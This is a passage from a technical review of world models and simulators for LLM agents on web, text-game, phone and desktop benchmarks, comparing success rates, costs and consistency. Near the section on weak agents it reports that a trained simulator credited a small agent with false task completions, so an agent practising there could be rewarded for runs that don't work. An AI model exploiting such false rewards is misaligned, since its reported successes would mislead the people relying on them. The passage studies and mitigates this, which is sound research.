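WMA's gain varied a lot between websites. With GPT-4o-mini, success rose from 11.6% to 22.3% on the map site and from 3.1% to 8.7% on the code-hosting site, but only from 18.8% to 19.3% on the shopping site. Chae and colleagues suggest that the shopping site is harder to learn because every search returns different products. The agent can't see these products before it searches, just as it can't see what is in a closed drawer in ALFWorld.

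Of 50 faulty predictions that Chae and colleagues examined, 42% described things that were not on the next page, such as products the shop does not sell. Another 26% misjudged how a page element works. In one of these cases, the model predicted the right search results even though the agent had not cleared the old text from the search box. A further 24% were true but too vague to be useful.

### Prompted and trained predictions

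WebDreamer allows a direct comparison, because Gu and colleagues changed the world model and left the rest of the agent alone.

| World model | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, prompted | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, prompted | 21.0 | 31.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Dreamer-7B, trained | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

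Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 4 to 5 points on each test, bringing it close to GPT-4o's. Training on another 25,000 examples from each VisualWebArena site raised its score on that benchmark to 23.2%, although it did not improve on the site modelled on Reddit. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the site's long, text-heavy pages.

WMA's 200-task test gave a similar result. Replacing the trained world model with a prompted GPT-4o-mini lowered the success rate from 22.0% to 17.5%, slightly below that of the agent that scored actions without predictions. With 200 tasks the standard error is almost 3 points, so this result would be weak evidence on its own. Together, the two papers are reasonable evidence that training on recorded interaction gives a small model knowledge it otherwise lacks, but they don't show that training works better than prompting a much larger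 model.

### Looking further than one step

WebDreamer can also predict several steps ahead. The world model predicts a change to the page, and the policy proposes an action for the imagined page. These steps repeat, and then the scorer rates the whole sequence. On Online-Mind2Web, a horizon of one step worked best. Success fell with two or three steps but stayed above that of the agent without lookahead.

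Gu and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the imagined actions. At the second step, the policy tends to propose whatever action would complete the task, even if the predicted page has no button for it. Every first click then seems to lead to success, so the scores no longer distinguish between the candidates.

Predicting only a description of what changes may add to the problem, because it leaves out most of the page. At later steps, the model has to work from the original screenshot and a list of imagined edits. Li and colleagues note in their survey that this format is competitive with full page text over short horizons but degrades fastest over longer ones. They also describe a compromise, DynaWeb (2026), which predicts the change and applies it to the old page to build the full new page.

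Chae and colleagues avoided long imagined sequences by searching deeper in the real browser and using predictions only to compare candidates at each level. The success rate was 19.6% with three candidates at each of three levels and 20.5% with nine candidates one step ahead, so searching deeper did not help for the same amount of exploration.

### Real actions, time and irreversible mistakes

Instead of predicting an action's outcome, an agent can try the action and go back if the outcome was bad. A tree-search agent does this in the real browser, where it goes back by resetting the website and repeating the earlier actions. Both papers compare their systems with the same tree-search agent, which succeeded more often, with 19.2% against WMA's 16.6% on WebArena and 26.2% against WebDreamer's 23.6% on VisualWebArena.

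Tree search was also much slower. A WebArena task took about 748 seconds with tree search and 140 with WMA. Tree search also cost 6.8 times as much in model fees, partly because it processes images. On VisualWebArena, tree search needed 12 to 16 minutes per task, compared with three to four for WebDreamer and less than a minute and a half for the agent without lookahead. Tree search is hardly practical on a live site, where the agent can't undo a submitted order.

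Gu and colleagues also counted real actions. Dividing the average count by the success rate gives the number of real actions per completed task, shown in the last three columns.

| Site | Actions, no lookahead | Actions, tree search | Actions, WebDreamer | Per success, no lookahead | Per success, tree search | Per success, WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifieds | 3.4 | 9.9 | 4.1 | 19 | 37 | 18 |
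| Reddit | 5.1 | 13.6 | 5.2 | 36 | 66 | 30 |
| Shopping | 4.5 | 11.4 | 4.5 | 23 | 39 | 17 |

WebDreamer takes far fewer actions than tree search, but no fewer than the ordinary agent. It succeeds more often than the ordinary agent, so more of its actions belong to successful runs, but this does not show whether it wasted fewer steps on any single task.

Both papers cite irreversible mistakes as a reason to predict an action's result before taking it. Chae and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps buying non-refundable flight tickets, and Gu and colleagues mention submitted orders and changed privacy settings. Neither paper counts such mistakes, so the claim that lookahead prevents them rests on examples and on the agents taking fewer real actions than tree search. (*From Word to World* later tested a check before checkout in a simulated shop.) The two papers also don't report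 invalid or repeated actions. WebDreamer's program stops a run when the agent repeats an action more than three times, but Gu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

Training also requires real actions, so some of the trial and error moves from use to training. Dreamer-7B's 3.1 million training examples come from random clicking and typing on real websites, which is blind trial and error. But the same training serves every later task, and a program that avoids logins and payments can collect most of the data safely.

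### New tests in 2026

*World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reran WebDreamer with a newer model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, in every role. Lookahead made no difference on VisualWebArena, where the success rate was 22.7% with and without it. On all 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web, success rose from 12.7% without lookahead to 14.7% with it, a gain of six tasks.

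Their own agent, WAC, sends the judge's reasons back to the policy when all the candidates look bad, and the policy proposes new actions before anything happens on the site. WebDreamer would have to execute one of the candidates anyway. WAC can also get advice from the world model before making its first proposals. It reached 24.5% and 16.0% on the two tests, completing four more tasks than WebDreamer on each.

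Other models gained more. GLM-4.5V completed 21.4% of the 56 classifieds tasks without lookahead, 33.9% with WebDreamer and 37.5% with WAC. Lookahead evidently helps some models more than others, although 56 tasks are too few to say how much more. Shen and colleagues used only prompted world models, so the rerun does not test trained ones like Dreamer-7B.

A trained world model for desktop software also produced small gains. *Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers Word, Excel and PowerPoint, where a wrong edit can spoil a document. The system writes a description of the change, and an image model draws the next screenshot from it. It was trained on recorded actions in the real programs, with descriptions by GPT-5. The predicted screenshots raised the task scores of four agents by 0.6 to 2.9 points, for example from 45.6 to 47.2 with GPT-4o. When the agents saw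 the description as well as the screenshot, two of the four scored lower than with no prediction. Guan and colleagues write that previews help agents escape loops of useless actions, but they give no count of such loops.

### Prediction or a second look?

Lookahead shows the agent predicted outcomes, but it also makes the agent compare several actions, which could help by itself. Gu and colleagues tested this on the shopping tasks by having GPT-4o score the candidate actions without predictions. This helped a little, but much less than the full system did.

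*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* repeats the comparison on WebArena-Lite, a smaller set of WebArena tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Success was 13.9% with a single proposed action, 21.8% when GPT-4o chose among five, and 28.5% when it also saw a prediction for each. Choosing among five actions therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the gain, and the predictions account for the rest. The world model was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever its description let a judge pick the real next page over the result of another action. It scored 80.8% in the matching test, compared with 74.5% for Dreamer-7B. Nobody ran the full agent with Dreamer-7B, so it is unknown how much this training contributes to the final success rate.

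Evidence from phones is less favourable. In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave different judges the same candidate actions and predicted screens for 3,000 recorded steps in Android apps. Compared with taking the policy's first choice, lookahead raised the share of correct actions by 2.5 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge but lowered it by 1.4 points with a 7-billion-parameter model.

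They then trained two versions of a judge on recorded correct actions, one with predicted screens in its input and one without. The judge without predictions scored a correct candidate above an incorrect one about 95% of the time, and adding predictions changed this by less than 0.1 percentage points. In complete tasks on Android phones, with Llama 4 Maverick proposing the actions, the success rate was 18.1% when the agent took the model's first choice, 25.3% with lookahead and a prompted judge, and 34.5% with the trained judge and no predictions.

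This seems to conflict with a result in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, where predictions also helped a trained judge. Its accuracy at ranking the best of five web actions first rose from 55.8% to 72.7% with predictions. However, the 55.8% figure comes from an earlier paper, whereas Tang and colleagues trained both of their judges themselves, so their comparison is cleaner. But they tested only one kind of prediction there, a rendered phone screen. Their web results are mixed. On simple web tasks, lookahead beat the trained judge with a small policy (38.9% against 32.0%) and lost to it with a large one (40.8% against 44.4%).

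In a third test, reported in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted WebDreamer to 360 desktop tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work on a Linux computer. With Qwen3-VL-32B in all roles and a limit of 15 steps, a judge without predictions scored 43.8%, and adding WebDreamer's one-step predictions lowered the score to 41.4%. With 50 steps, the scores were nearly equal, at 47.4% without predictions and 47.0% with them.

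Written instructions helped much more. When the policy and the judge both received a tutorial for the task, the success rate without predictions rose to 51.7% at 15 steps and 57.4% at 50. Adding real screenshots of future states, the most accurate predictions possible, then made no significant difference, largely because the judge often misread them.

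## From Word to World: training text simulators and testing their use

WMA and WebDreamer go back to the real website after every action, so a wrong prediction lasts for one step. A simulator that replaces the environment gets no such correction. It has to write every observation in full for as long as the agent keeps acting. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Word to World*, trained language models to do this for five text environments, measured their accuracy and tried three ways of using them. (Li and Wang are also the first two authors of the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*.)

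### Recording GPT-4o

The five environments are ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop, TextWorld and StableToolBench. TextWorld generates text adventures in which the player might have to open a trunk, take a key from it and unlock a door. StableToolBench consists of single requests to online services, and the model has to write the service's reply.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt the training tasks, with at most 50 turns per attempt. They recorded 40,000 trajectories each for ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld, and 70,000 for WebShop. They kept both failures and successes. ALFWorld had 2,420 training tasks, so GPT-4o attempted each about 17 times. For StableToolBench, they used 160,000 existing pairs of requests and replies.

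They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on these records. The model $M$ learns to produce

$$(\hat{o}_{t+1}, \hat{r}_{t+1}) \sim M(\cdot \mid c, h_t, a_t),$$

where $\hat{r}_{t+1}$ is 1 if the action completes the task and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is a description of the initial state, which only some of the environments provide. The history $h_t$ contains the agent's actions but not its written thoughts.

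One ALFWorld task is to put a pillow on an armchair. In the real game, the agent finds two pillows on the bed and enters "pick up pillow 1". The game returns "Nothing happens", because the right command is "take pillow 1 from bed 1". The agent asks for the list of commands, corrects itself and finishes in seven actions. In the simulated run, the agent enters "Take pillow 1", and the trained simulator also returns "Nothing happens". The simulator has learned which commands the game rejects, so the agent wastes the same steps as in the real game.

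### The initial state in the model's prompt

In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, $c$ lists things that the agent cannot see. In one ALFWorld task, the agent must cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but it reads only the names of the furniture, including ten cabinets and two drawers. The world model also reads that cabinet 3 is closed and contains mug 1, that mug 2 is on the countertop, and that the fridge contains a bowl, a cup, a lettuce and a tomato. In ScienceWorld, the world model reads a description of each room and a list of the task's subgoals.

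Because this list gives the mugs' locations, the result of opening cabinet 3 is no longer uncertain. The model still has to learn the game's rules and exact wording, and keep track of what the agent has moved.

This is reasonable for a simulator used in training because, as Li and colleagues point out, its operator can generate a random initial state for each practice task. But an agent in an unfamiliar kitchen has no such list, so the results in these two environments don't show how well the model could advise that agent. The same applies to their test in kinds of ALFWorld rooms absent from the training data. The simulator worked about as well there as in familiar rooms, but its prompt described what each room contained.

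TextWorld, WebShop and StableToolBench provide no such list, so the model has to infer everything from the history and from what it learned in training.

### Exact-match accuracy

In the strictest test, the model predicts a single step from a real history and the next action. A prediction counts as correct only if the observation and the completion signal both match the real ones exactly. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

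| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 44.45 | 45.78 | 7.86 | 58.20 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, 3 examples | 56.88 | 48.98 | 14.11 | 64.62 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, 10 examples | 63.64 | 58.45 | 42.16 | 71.21 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3 examples | 77.04 | 73.08 | 49.12 | 56.65 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 99.87 | 98.60 | 70.60 | 79.05 | 48.90 |
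| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 99.71 | 98.64 | 70.45 | 77.24 | 49.25 |

Training made by far the largest difference. Adding examples to the prompt helped GPT-4o only up to a point. With 50 examples, it still scored just 64.46% on ALFWorld and 66.67% on WebShop. On WebShop, though, ten examples brought GPT-4o within 8 points of the trained model.

The test probably exaggerates the gap, because it also penalises harmless differences in wording, and a prompted model has few chances to learn the game's phrasing. In one TextWorld run, the real game describes a door with "it is what it is, a wooden door", while the trained model writes that the door "looks well-built". That counts as an error, although the difference doesn't affect the game.

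Other errors matter a great deal. In StableToolBench, one request is for the bank codes of Japan. The real service returns entries such as AEON Bank with its actual code, while the trained model returns a correctly formatted but made-up entry, "Mukamal Bank" with the code 01234567. The model could return the real entries only if it had memorised the service's database.

Softer measures of similarity don't solve the problem. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took WebShop pages and removed either some irrelevant products or the one product the agent needed. On BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, the pages missing irrelevant products scored 0.86 and the pages missing the needed product scored 0.97. The latter scored higher because they had lost less text, even though the agent could no longer succeed on them.

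### The consistency ratio

A second test lets an agent complete whole tasks inside the simulator. Li and colleagues record the agent's actions there and replay them in the real environment, without letting the agent change anything. The consistency ratio is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{success rate of the replayed actions}}{\text{success rate when the agent acts directly in the real environment}}.$$

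GPT-4o, for example, succeeded on 58.00% of ALFWorld tasks when acting directly in the real environment. The actions it took in the simulator, a trained Qwen2.5-7B, succeeded on 57.44% when replayed in the real environment, a ratio of 0.99. In WebShop, the two rates were 29.36% and 16.51%, a ratio of 0.56.

| Agent | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
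| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| All seven agents | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The simulator is less reliable on WebShop because it has to invent search results. If a product is missing from the invented page, or appears in a different place, a click that worked in the simulator may fail in the shop. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Most of the loss therefore came from lacking catalogue data, and the model simulated the rest of the site well. This fix requires access to the real search engine.

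Some failures are simpler. In about 10% of WebShop cases, the model stopped the list of available clicks right after the opening bracket, which left the agent with nothing to click. In about another 5%, the model began repeating fragments of the instruction during a long run. A format checker could probably catch many of these errors. In ALFWorld, the model put an object in the wrong place in only about 0.5% of cases.

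Small differences in the ratio mean little, because the replay and direct rates seem to come from different task sets. GPT-5's replay rate in WebShop is 31.19%, which fits 34 out of 109 tasks, but its direct rate of 51.00% doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 109.

The ratio also compares totals, so it can be high even if the agent succeeds on different tasks in the two conditions. Huang and colleagues tested the same trained WebShop model with Qwen3-8B as the agent on 200 tasks. The agent completed 29 tasks directly and 24 on replay, a ratio of 0.83, but only 10 tasks were in both groups. The share of directly solved tasks that were also solved on replay was therefore 0.34, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4o and 0.73 for GPT-5. This mismatch may not matter much for training data, because any successful run is useful, but it matters when someone uses the simulator to find out whether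 an agent can do a particular task.

### Compounding error

The model predicts each observation from a history that includes its own earlier predictions, so an early mistake can cause later ones. Suppose the model is right at each step with probability $p$, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the run. Then a run of $n$ steps has no errors with probability $p^n$.

The trained model's 99.87% accuracy on ALFWorld would leave about 96% of 30-step runs free of errors (0.9987³⁰). Claude's 77.04% would leave about 1 in 2,500. On WebShop, the trained model's 79.05% would leave only about 10% of 10-step runs free of errors, and runs in Huang and colleagues' experiments average roughly ten steps.

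Measured consistency in WebShop is 0.67, far above 10%. Many of the errors counted by exact match are harmless. If the model leaves out a product that the agent would never have clicked, the agent acts the same way and the replay succeeds. Errors probably also cluster, which leaves more runs with none. For example, an unusual search may produce several wrong pages in one run. The two numbers also measure different things, because the consistency ratio is relative to the agent's direct success and doesn't count errors in runs that would have failed anyway.

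Results may also be worse than the formula gives, because exact match is measured on real histories, whereas in a simulated run the model has to continue from its own mistakes. The resulting drift seems to be mild in trained models. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) tracked it with automatic checks of the simulated state. Ordinary language models, which write text from left to right, passed 96.1% of the checks in the first five steps and 89.4% after step 25.

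However, a simulated run can fail on replay if the simulator accepts even one command that the environment refuses. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, ran the same test in ALFWorld with a simulator that was prompted but not trained. The agent succeeded on 93% of tasks directly and on 97% inside the simulator, but only 3% of its simulated runs worked when replayed in the real game. In one failed run, the agent used a "put" command that ALFWorld does not support. The simulator reported that the object was in place and kept its later responses consistent with that, so the agent completed the task in the simulator, while the replay never got past that step.

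Long and colleagues then gave the simulator a program that tracks the current state and a reference book of rules and recorded examples, compiled from 40 successful ALFWorld trajectories. They did not train the model. Success inside the simulator fell to 88%, but success on replay rose to 85%, a ratio of 0.91. This ratio is not directly comparable with the 0.96 reported by Li and colleagues, because the agents and tasks differ. Still, a strong prompted model with good records may need far fewer than 40,000 trajectories.

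A planner can worsen the effect of a simulator's errors, because when it picks the plan with the best predicted result from many, it tends to pick one that the simulator overrates. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this as a known problem in older work on planning with learned models. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found it in games with several players, where the model didn't know what the opponents would do. As the number of candidate actions grew, the predicted gain rose but the real gain did not.

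### How much data, and from which agents

Li and colleagues varied the number of training trajectories. In the three text games, accuracy levelled off at around 20,000, so half of their data would have been enough. In WebShop it kept improving up to about 70,000, and in StableToolBench it was still rising at 160,000. Similarly, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned most of the rules of the text games, while accuracy in WebShop and StableToolBench improved with larger models. This would be expected if the games consist mainly of rules and the other two environments mainly of facts about particular products and services.

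Training one model on several environments at once, with 1,000 trajectories from each, also raised accuracy, most of all in TextWorld and WebShop. The exception was StableToolBench, where a model trained on that environment alone did better.

The choice of agent for the recordings also matters. Outside ALFWorld, GPT-4o-mini has lower ratios than the stronger agents, which Li and colleagues attribute to its odd actions, rarely taken by GPT-4o in the recordings. They tested this explanation in ScienceWorld by training one simulator on 4,000 GPT-4o trajectories and another on 1,000 trajectories from each of four agents (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B). GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 with the first simulator to 0.81 with the second, even though it was not one of the four agents.

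That is the most striking result of the experiment, but it is not typical. GPT-4o-mini completes few ScienceWorld tasks, so the rise means its replay success rate was 10.3% instead of 6.2%, a difference of about eight tasks. Of the three other agents that supplied no training data, GPT-4-turbo improved, GPT-4.1 stayed the same and Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse. Among the four that did supply data, the average ratio fell from 0.81 to 0.79. Varied recordings probably help with weak agents, but the experiment is too small to show a general benefit.

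Huang and colleagues found a more serious problem with weak agents. In TextWorld, they ran Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, inside the trained simulator, where it appeared to complete 85 of 200 tasks but actually completed none. GPT-4o solves nearly every TextWorld task, so its recordings contain few failed runs, and the simulator may never have learned what failure looks like. An agent that practises in such a simulator could receive rewards for runs that don't work.

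They reduced the problem with further training by reinforcement learning. The reward compares the predicted observation with the real one by their effect on the next action:

$$R = -\left|\,\ell(a_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, \hat{o}_{t+1}) - \ell(a_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, o_{t+1})\,\right|.$$

Here $a_{t+1}$ is the action that the recorded agent took next, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that a fixed language model assigns to it. A page that lacks the needed product makes the recorded click improbable and gets a low reward, even if its text is very similar to the real page's. A page that makes the correct click too obvious also loses reward.

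After this training, false successes for Qwen3-0.6B fell from 85 to 19. In WebShop, the share of Qwen3-8B's directly solved tasks that also worked on replay rose from 0.34 to 0.48, while exact-match accuracy barely changed (79.05% to 79.19%). A simulator can therefore become more useful to an agent without getting many more observations exactly right. The share rose by only 0.01 with GPT-5, and each model was trained only once, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

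### Checking a purchase before checkout

In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and the agent can't undo it. Li and colleagues therefore let the agent try the purchase in the world model first. If the model predicts success, the agent buys the product. If not, the agent goes back to shopping and can check again later, up to a fixed number of times. The table shows the success rate in percent.

| Agent | No check | Up to 2 checks | Up to 4 checks | Up to 10 checks |
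|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.99 | 7.50 | 7.55 | 7.59 |
| GPT-4o | 29.36 | 32.41 | 33.94 | 34.86 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.73 | 33.33 | 27.05 | 29.37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.14 | 23.59 | 23.59 | 23.08 |
| GPT-5 | 51.00 | 53.27 | 53.77 | 53.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.00 | 31.00 | 29.50 | 28.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.00 | 62.00 | 65.00 | 64.00 |

All seven agents did better with checks, but most of the gains are small. GPT-4o's percentages are consistent with a rise from 32 to 38 successes out of 109 tasks, and GPT-5's gain of at most 2.77 points could easily be chance. The improvement across all seven agents is stronger evidence than any single agent's gain, although they faced largely the same tasks.

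Allowing more checks did not steadily improve results. An earlier version of the paper, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), also tested a limit of 50 checks, at which GPT-5 fell back to 51.50% while GPT-4o rose to 36.70%. It attributes this to repeated checks changing the agent's history and therefore its behaviour, which takes the agent further from the situations in the training data. Another possible reason is that an agent with many attempts will eventually get a wrong product past an imperfect check.

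When the agent is ready to buy, it already has the request and the product page, so the world model's check is mainly a judgement of whether the two match. A model trained only to make that judgement might do just as well, as might a prompt asking the agent to compare them again, but Li and colleagues tested neither. They also don't report how many wrong purchases the check prevented. Preventing one doesn't guarantee success, because the agent can still run out of steps before it finds the right product.

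Huang and colleagues used the same WebShop model for lookahead at every step, with five candidate actions. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 19.0% to 26.0%, and Qwen3-8B's from 14.5% to 24.0%. Using their model with additional training raised these rates by only another 0.5 and 1.5 points. They report no comparison with an agent that chooses among five actions without predictions, although choosing this way has by itself helped web agents. Each step also takes seven model calls.

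### Practice data and a head start for RL

The second use is to produce training data. Li and colleagues collected 1,000 successful trajectories from the real environment and 1,000 from the simulator, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either set or a mixture. In ScienceWorld, the agent trained on simulated runs did as well as the one trained on real runs, and using all 2,000 worked best. Training on simulated runs was also competitive in WebShop. The simulator's own output determined which of its runs counted as successful, so some may have been false successes, but evidently not enough to make the training ineffective.

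From Word to World used a different agent, a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model already trained by RL, to collect both sets so that the simulator wouldn't merely repeat GPT-4o's recorded runs. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that a fairly capable agent was available before the simulated data existed.

The result doesn't yet show a saving in real interactions. In ScienceWorld, the simulator needed 40,000 real trajectories to replace 1,000. Even Feng and colleagues' complete GRPO run in ALFWorld took fewer than half as many attempts as were recorded for one simulator. Training a simulator is worthwhile only if many agents train in it, or if the recordings already exist, as they might for a company that logs its customer-service system. Qwen-AgentWorld, a later and much larger simulator, is used to train agents by RL in this way.

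For the third use, Li and colleagues dropped the separate simulator and trained the agent itself on next-state prediction. The agent first learned to predict observations from 1,000 trajectories, then learned to imitate actions from 1,000 trajectories, and finally trained by GRPO in the real environment. It ended with a higher success rate in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld than an agent that skipped the first stage, and Li and colleagues put the gain in ScienceWorld at 15%. The agent that skipped the stage also had less training overall, so a fairer comparison would have given it more trajectories to imitate. RWML develops the same idea into a full training method.

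The three experiments show that a trained simulator can raise success rates. They don't include counts of steps, invalid actions or repeated actions, so they don't establish whether the agent succeeds with less trial and error.

### Imagined and learned transitions

An LLM agent without a separate world model still predicts outcomes whenever it plans on the assumption that an action will work. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) compares these imagined transitions with the predictions of a small network trained on real transitions, and it counts invalid actions.

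Song and Cai's tasks are workflows drawn as graphs. Each node is a subtask with a status such as pending, completed or failed, and some subtasks must wait for others. At each step, the agent chooses an action and writes down which statuses it expects to change. Suppose it completes node 3 and expects node 7 to be completed too, although node 7 is still waiting for node 4. They call this a hallucinated state and measure the share of expected statuses that turn out wrong.

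The trained networks have fewer than 100,000 parameters. For each available action, the network predicts the new statuses, whether the action is valid, and how risky and useful it is. In the hybrid system, the agent reads these predictions for selected actions before choosing. A program then compares the agent's predicted changes with the network's and prompts the agent to reconsider if they differ too much.

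| Planner | Success | Invalid actions | Hallucinated states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that replans after each step | 66.8% | 16.9% | 20.5% |
| Agent with a separate verifier | 68.4% | 6.2% | 19.3% |
| Trained network with tree search | 62.5% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Hybrid | 83.8% | 6.5% | 7.9% |

The network made fewer wrong predictions than the agent but was worse at finishing tasks, and a hybrid of the two did best. A verifier without a trained world model reduced invalid actions as much as the hybrid but hardly improved success.

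These figures are weak evidence about real agents, because Song and Cai generated them with a program, not a language model. The program imitates an agent's choices and errors, with error rates set from five real runs of GPT-4o-mini. The table therefore shows what would happen if agents behaved as the program assumes.

They also tested GPT-4o-mini itself. It completed every task on the same four kinds of workflow even without the network, so the network could not improve its success rate. Adding the network cut hallucinated states from 17.6% to 3.5% and raised token use by about 20%. The agent saw the true statuses after each action, which limited the harm from wrong expectations. In a harder live test, where the agent had to navigate a large database of linked facts, the network raised success from 83.3% to 87.2% and token use by about 75%.

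## Giving agents a perfect simulator

When lookahead with a learned world model fails to help, either the predictions were wrong or the agent used them poorly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) ruled out wrong predictions in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* by giving agents an exact copy of the environment. An agent can try actions in the copy and see what happens, without changing the original, before acting in the original.

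### Four tasks and three conditions

The agents are nine vision-language models, which read images as well as text. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a gift box without falling into a hole. In Navigation, it sees a simulated home in first person and has to find and approach an object. In PrimitiveSkill, it controls a robot arm that moves blocks. In Sokoban, it solves puzzles by pushing boxes onto targets, and no model solved more than 14% of them. The published percentages imply 64 tasks each for FrozenLake and Sokoban, 300 for Navigation and 256 for PrimitiveSkill.

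PrimitiveSkill shows how a simulator can help. The agent gets a list of block positions without colours, so it may not know which position belongs to the red cube. It can pick up the block at one position in the simulator and look at the resulting picture.

Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, the prompt doesn't mention a simulator. In the second, the agent decides at every turn whether to send its next one to three actions to the simulator or to the real environment. In the third, the prompt instructs the agent to simulate before every real move. Each run lasts at most 15 turns.

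### Success with and without the simulator

The table shows success rates over all four tasks, and how many runs used the optional simulator at least once. All figures are percentages.

| Model | No simulator | Optional | Forced | Runs using the optional simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 22 | 4 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 30 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 43 | 16 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 38 | 21 |
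| Llama-4-Maverick | 35 | 27 | 23 | >99 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42 | 38 | 27 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 20 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40 | 34 | 24 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37 | 33 | 24 | 22 |

With optional access to the simulator, six models did worse, two did slightly better and one stayed the same. All nine did worse when they had to use it. The best result with optional access was GPT-5's on FrozenLake, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89%, a gain of eight tasks.

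It's hard to say how much of this the simulator caused. GPT-5 used it in only 13 of the 64 FrozenLake runs, but the outcome changed on 16 tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used it in one of 300 Navigation runs, but 93 outcomes changed, 46 for the better and 47 for the worse. Each model attempted each task once per condition, so these changes must come mostly from chance or from the longer prompt. They largely cancel out in the averages, but they add enough noise that a difference of 4 points over 684 tasks is only about two standard errors. The clearest evidence of harm comes from Llama-4-Maverick, which used the simulator in almost every run. With access, it failed 134 tasks that it had solved without access, and solved 79 that it had failed.

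### Three ways to waste a correct prediction

Qian and colleagues reviewed 60 cases by hand to find out why access helped or hurt, then had GPT-4o label the rest. GPT-4o's main label matched the human one in 49 of the 60.

Some agents tended to simulate only the move they already favoured, which can't reveal a better move they haven't thought of. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several candidates and comparing the results. In WMA and WebDreamer, a fixed program does this, whereas these agents had to think of doing it themselves.

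Other agents misread the simulator's output. It returns up to three pictures, and the agent has to work out from them whether the move helped. The judge in the desktop tests by Nguyen and colleagues had the same problem.

Many failures in the agent tasks were loops in which the agent simulated, revised its plan and simulated again without making progress in the real environment. This is still blind trial and error, but it happens in the simulator, where it does no damage but uses up turns.

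Runs with more simulator calls also succeeded less often, but agents probably call the simulator more on hard tasks, so this doesn't show that the calls caused the failures. The forced condition is a better test, though also a flawed one, because it raises the number of calls on easy and hard tasks alike.

### The cost of a simulated turn

In Qian and colleagues' procedure, simulated turns count towards the 15-turn limit, so an agent that simulates before each move gets about seven real turns. Subtracting the average number of simulator calls from the average number of turns gives an estimate of how many turns were real.

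| Model | Real turns, no simulator | Real turns, optional | Simulated turns, optional | Real turns, forced | Simulated turns, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.3 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 8.7 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 9.6 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 7.8 |

GPT-4o-mini's drop to 4% is unsurprising because it spent all but two of its turns in the simulator. The stronger models' results also fit this explanation. GPT-4o averaged 11 turns in Navigation without a simulator, so the turn limit was tight, and forced use cut its success there from 35% to 21%. In FrozenLake it averaged fewer than four turns, and its success stayed at 58%. GPT-5's success in FrozenLake rose to 91% with forced use. But the turn limit can't explain every result, since Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 59% to 39% in FrozenLake, where it averaged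 only six turns with forced use.

Forcing agents to use the simulator replaced some real trial and error. GPT-4o took about 21 real turns per completed task without the simulator and 17 when forced to use it, although it completed fewer tasks when forced. The share of valid actions rose for eight of the nine models, from 59% to 82% for GPT-4o, but this share may include actions tried in the simulator.

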